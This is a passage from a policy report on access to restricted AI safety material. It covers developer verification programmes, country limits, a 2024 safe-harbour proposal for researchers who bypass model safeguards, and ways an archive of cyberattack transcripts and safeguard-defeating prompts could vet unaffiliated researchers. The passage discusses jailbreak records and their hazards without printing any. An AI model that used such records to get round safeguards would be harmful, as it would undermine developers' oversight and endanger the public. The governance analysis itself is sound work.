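| What the public terms said | Programmes out of ten |
|---|---|
| Stated at least one condition for applicants | 9 |
| Had a hard filter on the type of institution | 5 |
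| Had no such filter | 5 |
| Did not say who was liable for use or for added participants | 5 to 7 |
| Did not say how long access lasted | 6 |
| Did not report any measure of use or results | 7 |
| Did not set out a clear route from award to use without further action by an institution | 8 to 9 |

The five programmes without a filter are encouraging for unaffiliated researchers but may not accept them, since a programme could accept every type of institution and still require applicants to belong to one.

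The ranges come from two rounds of coding, both done with the help of AI models. The results matched for all ten programmes on whether they filtered by institution, but for only six on liability and five on the route from award to use. The same documents were coded as having 54 eligibility conditions in one round and 37 in the other, mainly because some requirements were split up in one round but treated as a single item in the other. The last row of the table includes unclear cases, so it does not show that eight or nine programmes prevented anyone from using an award. Even where the results matched, both rounds could contain the same mistake because both relied on AI help.

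Lavinda also described what happened at an unnamed US university after she was awarded a workspace with 25 seats. She wanted supervised students to use it with published papers and public data. Under the university's policy, staff were to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether her plan complied and what approval it needed. The system created a ticket automatically, but she had received no substantive answer 18 days later and still had none when she published the study.

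The case shows that an affiliation can slow a researcher down. A freelancer with the same award could have started work that day, although nobody would have checked whether the students or the data needed extra protection. The university had not rejected the request, and nobody outside it knows what caused the delay. A single case also cannot show how common such delays are, particularly when the researcher who chose it was personally involved.

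Lavinda suggests that programmes publish how many awards lead to use, how long that takes and whether the recipient's institution has given clearance. They could also publish how many unaffiliated people apply and how many succeed. Those figures would show whether programmes described as open to any researcher are open in practice.

Unclear liability may not matter much for a small grant for a public model, but it matters more when the developer relaxes the model's safeguards.

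### Models with fewer safeguards

Researchers cannot fully assess how much a model could help an attacker by testing only its public version. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and its Claude Fable models block professional biology queries. Developers give people they trust special access, which removes some of these blocks.

On 6 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access under its Cyber Verification Program for cybersecurity (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The levels are called Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, 2026). All three include Claude Mythos 5.1 and later models. Anthropic does not release Mythos 5.1 to the general public. The expanded program absorbed Project Glasswing, which had given Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. Participants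 accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer restrictions, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026).

It is unclear whether someone working alone can join. Anthropic's announcement refers to both qualifying security professionals and security teams, and Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes the participants as vetted professionals. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it invited organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply.

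At least one named person has got access to the cyber programme after an identity check. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, a post on his personal technology blog, van de Meer (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 stopped mid-session because a safeguard had classified his work as cybersecurity. He applied, completed the check and got access, apparently all on the same day. This was in September, before Anthropic expanded the programme, and it is unclear from his account whether he needed an employer. His case does show that Anthropic can verify a person directly, which is the part of the process an unaffiliated researcher would most need.

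Biology programmes rely more on organisations to grant access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for eligible life science organisations. Access lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work. In both rounds of coding, Lavinda found that the programme's terms divide liability between the parties. Separately, Anthropic said in August that it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life science professionals and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* offers expanded access only to vetted research organisations.

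OpenAI limits its special access for life science to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. It reviews their biosafety, security and planned work. Even approved users cannot get help making weapons. Applicants request the form from their OpenAI account representative, so someone without a contract may not be able to apply.

Involving an institution makes sense when the research will continue in a laboratory, because a university can inspect the laboratory, control dangerous materials and stop an unsafe experiment. But many AI safety researchers only want to measure a model's outputs, and have no laboratory to inspect. For them, the important questions are who they are, whether they might misuse an answer, and how securely they will store the results.

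A developer also has more control over a model it hosts than NIH has over a downloaded dataset. The model stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor requests and end a user's access. The model's answers are harder to control, because nobody can take back dangerous instructions once a user has read them. This is a reason to check people carefully before giving them access.

Developers have at least become more specific about their levels of access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) called developers' access decisions ad hoc and opaque. At the time, OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but didn't define a trusted party. Kembery and Reed proposed that each company publish a table showing what governments, auditors, researchers and the public could do with a model.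 The company would test the risks of each combination of user group and type of access, and say in advance when it would grant or withdraw access.

This would help independent researchers only if the table included them. A developer could publish a clear rule that excluded everyone without an institutional affiliation. It could also favour paying customers or researchers it expected to be friendly. The EU reduces that risk for some platform data by having a public authority vet researchers, whereas these programmes leave the decision to the company.

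### Country restrictions

OpenAI accepts applications to its Researcher Access Program only from countries where it offers its API. Anthropic's AI for Science rules exclude legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria, and of Crimea and the parts of eastern Ukraine that Russia calls the Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics.

This list overlaps with NIH's, but leaves out Venezuela and adds several other countries. Anthropic's rule also depends on a person's legal residence, not their institution, so a Chinese citizen who has settled in Germany could apply.

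Governments can also change the rules suddenly. In 2026 the US government restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic had restored access by early July, according to HLTH (2026), but ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. It is unclear whether the same limit applies to the later Mythos models. If it does, a respected European institute might not be able to repeat a test that an American company could run.

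### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Developers choose the researchers in their access programmes in advance. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers also protect anyone who tests a public model in good faith, whoever employs them.

At the time, developers' terms of service prohibited many methods that safety researchers use, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. Southen co-authored the proposal and is the only author listed without an institution.

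Their evidence about access programmes came from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it may not be representative. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances. People without connections might get no reply or an unexplained rejection.

The proposal had two parts. One was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. Researchers would have to avoid other people's private data, report problems promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. The company could not reserve the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

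Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts. It could let trusted universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, ideally with an independent reviewer.

Longpre and colleagues took the idea of judging researchers by their conduct from an earlier proposal about social media research. The protection applies only if researchers have followed the rules and can justify their actions afterwards, so a criminal would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher. Someone like Southen would not need a university to vouch for him, and companies would not be asked to choose their own critics.

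Judging researchers' conduct afterwards works best when a mistake would do limited harm. It suits tests of models that the public can already use, since a malicious person could try the same prompts anyway. It is a poor way to decide who receives instructions for making a pathogen, because punishment would come too late. A safe harbour would let more people produce their own test records, which is often the most practical way to check a company's claims about a public model, but it would not give them access to the developer's records.

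In one version of the technical safe harbour, universities or nonprofits would approve researchers and be responsible for any misuse through the researchers' accounts. They would act much like host organisations, and might be just as reluctant to accept someone they don't know. The proposal's precedent was the University of Michigan's role as intermediary for Meta's data, and Michigan's archive for those data, SOMAR, requires an affiliation.

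Before the proposal was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and widened its existing safe harbour to include research on model vulnerabilities and "academic model safety research". The word "academic" could leave independent researchers unsure whether the safe harbour covers them, and Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still ambiguous.

It is unclear how many other developers have adopted similar protections since then. OpenAI still requires safety researchers to follow its usage policies, and tells those who believe it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, focuses on how people use its products, not on who they are, but allows Anthropic to suspend someone it suspects of a violation. Neither company's terms mention the independent review that Longpre and colleagues wanted for such decisions.

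## Three AI safety researchers and a small nonprofit apply under each rule

Suppose an archive holds restricted evaluation material from several AI developers, such as transcripts of models attempting cyberattacks, and has to decide who may read it. It could copy the access rule that NIH, ICPSR, PhysioNet or the EU uses. It could also copy the rule at either of two British enclaves, ONS's Secure Research Service and the UK Data Service's SecureLab. Four invented applicants show how much depends on the choice:

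- A researcher in London has a mathematics degree and two published papers, and lives on a personal grant with no employer.
- An American nonprofit that does AI safety research has four staff: a research director, an analyst, an executive director and someone who runs the computers.
- A lecturer has a permanent post at a university in Nairobi and supervises students there.
- A postdoc in Shanghai works in a professor's group at a Chinese university.

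### Outcomes under six rules

The table applies each published rule as written, including its limits on country and rank. No data holder has decided any of these cases, and a real committee might use its discretion to decide differently.

| Rule | London researcher | American nonprofit | Nairobi lecturer | Shanghai postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | No: not a permanent employee of an institution | Just possible: three people must fill three roles, and the requester must oversee staff | Possible: the university must register, sign and meet the security standard | No: the institution is in a barred country, and postdocs count as trainees |
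| ICPSR | No in most cases: an institution must sign | Probably: a nonprofit can sign, but needs a record of handling sensitive data | Probably: the university must sign and accept liability | Only as research staff: a more senior investigator must lead |
| ONS | Possible: the criteria do not mention employment, but the account form asks for an organisation | Only in Britain: no access from abroad | Only in Britain: no access from abroad | Only in Britain: no access from abroad |
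| SecureLab | No: a UK organisation must countersign | No: not a UK organisation | No: not a UK organisation | No: not a UK organisation |
| PhysioNet | Probably: the applicant signs alone, after identity and reference checks | Probably: each member of staff applies and signs separately | Probably: the applicant signs alone | Probably: the supervisor acts as reference |
| EU, non-public data | No: must belong to a research organisation | Probably: research must be its primary goal | Probably: an employment contract proves affiliation | Probably: no test of rank or country |

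PhysioNet's rule would probably admit all four applicants and SecureLab's would admit none, even though PhysioNet lets users download files and SecureLab keeps its data in an enclave. The archive doesn't have to combine looser eligibility rules with looser control of data, as PhysioNet does.

The threat of prosecution and prison is one part of the British system that the archive could not copy without a new law. The Digital Economy Act makes it a crime to disclose personal information, but a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards usually contains none. The archive could still expel the researcher for a leak.

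The nonprofit has just enough people to meet NIH's requirements. NIH bars all key personnel from holding two roles, so the analyst could not also serve as IT director. If the IT director resigned, the nonprofit would have to hire a replacement to keep meeting the rule. If the research director moved elsewhere, the nonprofit would have to make sure the director closed the project first, or tell the access committee immediately. Universities handle such departures routinely, but in a group of four, any one of them could end the research.

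The lecturer and the postdoc both work for universities, so affiliation alone does not explain their different results at NIH. The postdoc fails on both country and rank, and a promotion to professor would fix only the rank. The EU rule, as written, has no country or rank requirement, but a regulator could still reject the postdoc's security arrangements or insist on an enclave.

An archive run by an American developer would probably add its own list of excluded countries, since Anthropic already excludes legal residents of China from its science grants. The case for such a list is stronger here than for cancer statistics, because a government that obtained a working cyberattack could use it directly, whatever the researcher had promised.

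### How many researchers the choice affects

There seems to be no reliable count of AI safety researchers who live on personal grants. The nearest figures cover staff at organisations. According to a count from September 2025, the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 of them in technical research. Its compiler found organisations through Google and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

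Eighteen of the 70 technical entries have three or fewer people and no university or government body behind them. Together they have about 43 people, or 7% of the technical total. An archive that used NIH's rule would exclude all of them, because filling the rule's three roles would leave nobody to supervise. Three more independent organisations have exactly four people, like the invented nonprofit. The rule would also exclude many people at larger organisations, since only permanent senior staff can make a request.

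These figures are rough. Some of the 18 organisations are companies that may have other staff. A researcher at one university centre objected that the count gave his group 10 technical staff when it had about 18, and that it left out many Chinese groups. Correcting those mistakes would lower the share at very small organisations. But the count almost entirely omits people who work alone, all of whom would fail NIH's test. New small organisations also keep appearing. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded one.

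An affiliation rule probably affects a minority of the field, but losing that minority could matter more than its size suggests, because people with no ties to a developer are some of the most useful critics of its tests. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every leading AI company to give outside evaluators a place inside it. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to bring in differing viewpoints.

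A person on an independent grant could meet all those conditions of independence, but the letter asks companies to embed organisations. OpenAI took the same approach in November 2026, when it announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Many safety researchers complained that this fell far short of what the company had promised. The London researcher would have to join one of the four organisations to become an assessor.

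### Visiting posts

An unaffiliated researcher can try to get a visiting post at a university. Such a post would give the London researcher an institutional affiliation and usually a university email address, though often no salary. The university's signing official would sign the data use agreement.

A visiting position at a university would probably satisfy the EU, which accepts any legal association with a research organisation. It might also satisfy SecureLab, if the university is British and willing to take responsibility. NIH would refuse, because a visitor is not a permanent employee. A professor could perhaps list the visitor as research staff, as Pesta did with Fuerst, but the professor would then be making the request and be responsible for it.

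Universities set their own terms for visitors, so any fees vary. The university takes on a risk for someone it may not pay and cannot fire, so it has good reason to refuse a stranger. How well it supervises the visitor depends mostly on the professor who invited them. A professor who works on the same transcripts every week might notice a problem that a department providing only an affiliation would probably miss.

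### Fiscal sponsors

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and manages grants for projects that have no legal entity of their own. At least two American sponsors serve AI safety projects. One of them, Ashgro, describes an independent technical researcher who has won a grant as a strong candidate, and the London researcher closely fits that description. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, a sponsored project legally becomes part of Ashgro, which hires the project's leader as an employee.

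Lawyers call this arrangement Model A, and it is the borrowed affiliation that comes closest to supplying a real employer. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that the sponsor accepts ultimate legal responsibility for the project, including claims about its staff, and that creditors will ordinarily sue only the sponsor. A good sponsor also provides a board of directors, insurance and help with contracts. One of its officers could therefore provide the authorized signature that most data holders want on a data use agreement.

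NIH might still refuse. Its rule requires applicants to be permanent employees, while Ashgro recommends its service for projects that are or might be temporary. A researcher hired for a two-year grant would have a weak claim to being permanent. They would also need to oversee staff, and someone working alone has none.

Sponsorship could help a small team more. If the sponsor supplied the signing official and the IT director, a researcher and two assistants could fill the remaining roles without the administrative staff that a separate nonprofit needs. The researcher's job would still have to count as permanent.

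Other rules would treat the same sponsor differently. SecureLab would reject an American charity such as Ashgro, even though it can work with projects in most countries. The EU would ask whether the sponsor's primary goal is research. A charity that mainly administers other people's projects might fail that test, although it could argue that the projects are legally its own. Convergence Analysis, the other sponsor, has a stronger case for meeting it because it also runs its own research.

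The fees are fairly modest. Ashgro typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, or $4,500 to $9,000 on a $90,000 grant. Convergence Analysis charges about 7% but would turn that grant down, because it requires a project to spend at least $100,000 a year, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. A sponsor may also charge the project for extra insurance, legal advice or the cost of settling a lawsuit, according to Nonprofit Law Blog. After a breach, the researcher's own grant could be the first money used to cover these costs.

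Supervision is the weak point. Convergence Analysis manages the money, payroll and tax filings and checks that spending serves a charitable purpose, while the sponsored team does the research. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), some sponsors keep significant oversight of a project's activities and others allow more autonomy. Even a strict sponsor may have nobody who can tell whether a researcher is handling a dangerous transcript safely.

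A sponsor would have a strong reason to learn. A Model A sponsor and all its projects are a single institution, so under NIH's terms one careless project could end access for all of them. Because of that risk, a sponsor might supervise properly, or it might refuse to sign. It is unclear whether any AI safety sponsor has signed an agreement for restricted data.

### Institutes for independent scholars

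Some organisations give independent scholars an affiliation. The best known, the Ronin Institute, dissolved in September 2024. In April 2025, some of its former members set up a separate nonprofit in California, the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0). It charges fellows $100 a year and gives them an email address and an affiliation to put on their papers. Applicants need the equivalent of at least one year at university and must attend an event before they apply.

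The London researcher could join easily and would then pass any check that only compares an email address with an organisation's domain. But under RIIS 2.0's *Affiliation Agreement* (2026), membership does not create employment. The institute does not sponsor, supervise or review anyone's research, and members may not claim that it does. NIH would reject this affiliation, and a data holder that accepted it would get almost none of the oversight it expects from an institution.

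RIIS 2.0 probably would not sign now anyway. Volunteers run it, and it is still building the legal and administrative systems it would need to act as the applicant for a funded project. Before it could supervise research, its council would have to approve the change and adopt a full set of compliance rules.

RIIS 2.0 could discipline its members as an employer would, but only to a limited extent. Its code of conduct treats breaking a confidentiality agreement as a violation. A panel of three can investigate, and the council can suspend or expel the member. That might matter to someone who depends on the affiliation, but losing a $100 membership is a much milder punishment than losing a job.

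Borrowed affiliation also carries the risk that the host will close. When the original institute dissolved, it gave up or shut down its email, messaging and website hosting. A data holder relying on such a host could lose both its contact address for the researcher and the organisation responsible for them at the same time. An agreement with a small host should therefore specify who takes over if the host closes, or suspend access until someone does.

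IGDORE, the Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education, is a similar organisation. Rebecca Willén founded it in 2016 as a virtual research institute, according to Ronin Institute's *Better Know a Ronin Scholar*. In *And what is happening at IGDORE?*, Di Maio (2025), an affiliate, wrote that Willén had stepped down from the board and that another director had left. It is unclear whether IGDORE still operates, what joining would cost, or whether anyone there would sign for a researcher.

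IGDORE's *Code of Research Conduct*, dated July 2022, requires affiliates to promptly provide the data needed to verify their publications on request, and the institute expects them to publish their data and materials openly. A researcher using restricted transcripts would have promised the archive not to do either. The code's instruction to limit the risks of research might justify an exception, but IGDORE's commitment to open research still makes it an awkward choice to guarantee confidentiality.

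### Analysis by the archive's own staff

The archive could also avoid the problem by running the analysis itself, as Research Data Scotland arranges for researchers outside its approved organisations. Nobody would need to sign for the London researcher's handling of the data, because the researcher would never receive it. NIH's permanent-employee rule governs people who request access, so it would not obviously apply to someone who receives only a table of results. The archive's own employee would do all the handling, so supervision would be as close as possible. The main cost would be that employee's time, and a researcher on a small grant could probably not pay for much of it.

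Archive staff who analyze AI testing records may have a conflict of interest if the developer employs them. Suppose the researcher wants to know how often testers stopped an exercise just as the model began to succeed. If the archive belongs to the developer, colleagues of those testers would answer the question. They might unintentionally favor the company, for example by treating a doubtful case as a technical fault. An archive independent of the developers would reduce this conflict, and a second analyst could repeat a sample of the work.

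### Checks that could replace an employer

No borrowed affiliation does everything that data holders expect from an employer. The archive could instead use a separate check for each of the employer's five functions.

| Employer's job | Possible replacement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | Government or commercial identity check, repeated every year | Does not show whether the person is trustworthy |
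| Vouch for competence | Two references, examples of earlier work, and training with a test | Newcomers may not know anyone qualified to recommend them |
| Oversee ethics and security | Outside ethical review; supervised work in an enclave; checks on results | Staff must understand the material well enough to notice misuse |
| Accept liability | Personal undertaking, backed by insurance or a fiscal sponsor | Most individuals could pay little, and insurers may refuse |
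| Punish misuse | A ban that every participating archive enforces | Does not deter someone who no longer wants access |

The London researcher might first prove their identity online and send their references to a panel that no developer controls. After the training, they would spend their first sessions in an enclave beside a member of staff and start with less sensitive records. If those sessions went well, they could work alone while the enclave logged what they opened.

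Data holders already use most of these checks separately, but nobody seems to have tried all of them together on hazardous AI records. Doing so might be expensive for a small archive, but several developers could share one archive and split the cost.

The archive should apply most of the same checks to people with employers, since CSU's signature did not stop Pesta. A university could help by paying for training or providing an approved room, but its researchers would still have to go through the identity check and the supervised sessions.

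Liability remains the hardest part of an institution's role to replace, because few individuals could pay for the damage from a serious breach. Model A sponsors typically carry general liability insurance and liability cover for their directors, but it is unclear whether these policies would pay for harm caused by leaked test material, or whether any insurer would sell one that did.

An archive can reasonably ask for an institution's promise to pay when the likely losses are moderate. If a researcher leaked a set of test questions, for example, the developer might have to write new ones, and a university could pay for that but a freelancer could not. The lack of such a promise is a poor reason to exclude people from the most dangerous material, because no university could cover the harm from a leak and the archive has to prevent it.

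### What a reader can remember

An enclave can stop a researcher from taking a file, but not from remembering hazardous information in it. Nobody could memorise the genomes of 10,000 people, but a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may be only a sentence long, and the missing step in a dangerous laboratory procedure might fit in a short paragraph. A researcher who remembered either could repeat it in conversation a year later, even if every copy had been destroyed and the project's results had been checked.

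This is a serious objection to relying on an enclave, but it does little to justify an affiliation rule. A professor remembers what they read as well as a freelancer does, and keeps that knowledge after changing jobs. The threat of dismissal might make the professor more careful while the job lasts. But a leak by word of mouth would be very hard to trace, so an employer would rarely have the evidence to punish it.

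The archive could respond by sorting its records according to how much harm someone could do from memory. Long transcripts, large sets of questions and complicated attack code are hard to memorise, so an enclave protects them fairly well. A short prompt that defeats a safeguard is much less dangerous once the developer fixes the weakness, and the archive could withhold it until then. Answers about dangerous biology may stay dangerous for decades. The archive could remove those passages, have its own staff analyse them, or show them only to a few people who have passed a background investigation like the one for Special Sworn Status. A university post would be a poor substitute for that investigation, because universities hire mainly for research and teaching ability.

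Removing the dangerous passages can remove material that researchers need. To judge whether a developer's biology test was any good, a researcher has to read the questions and the correct answers, which the archive would be most reluctant to show.
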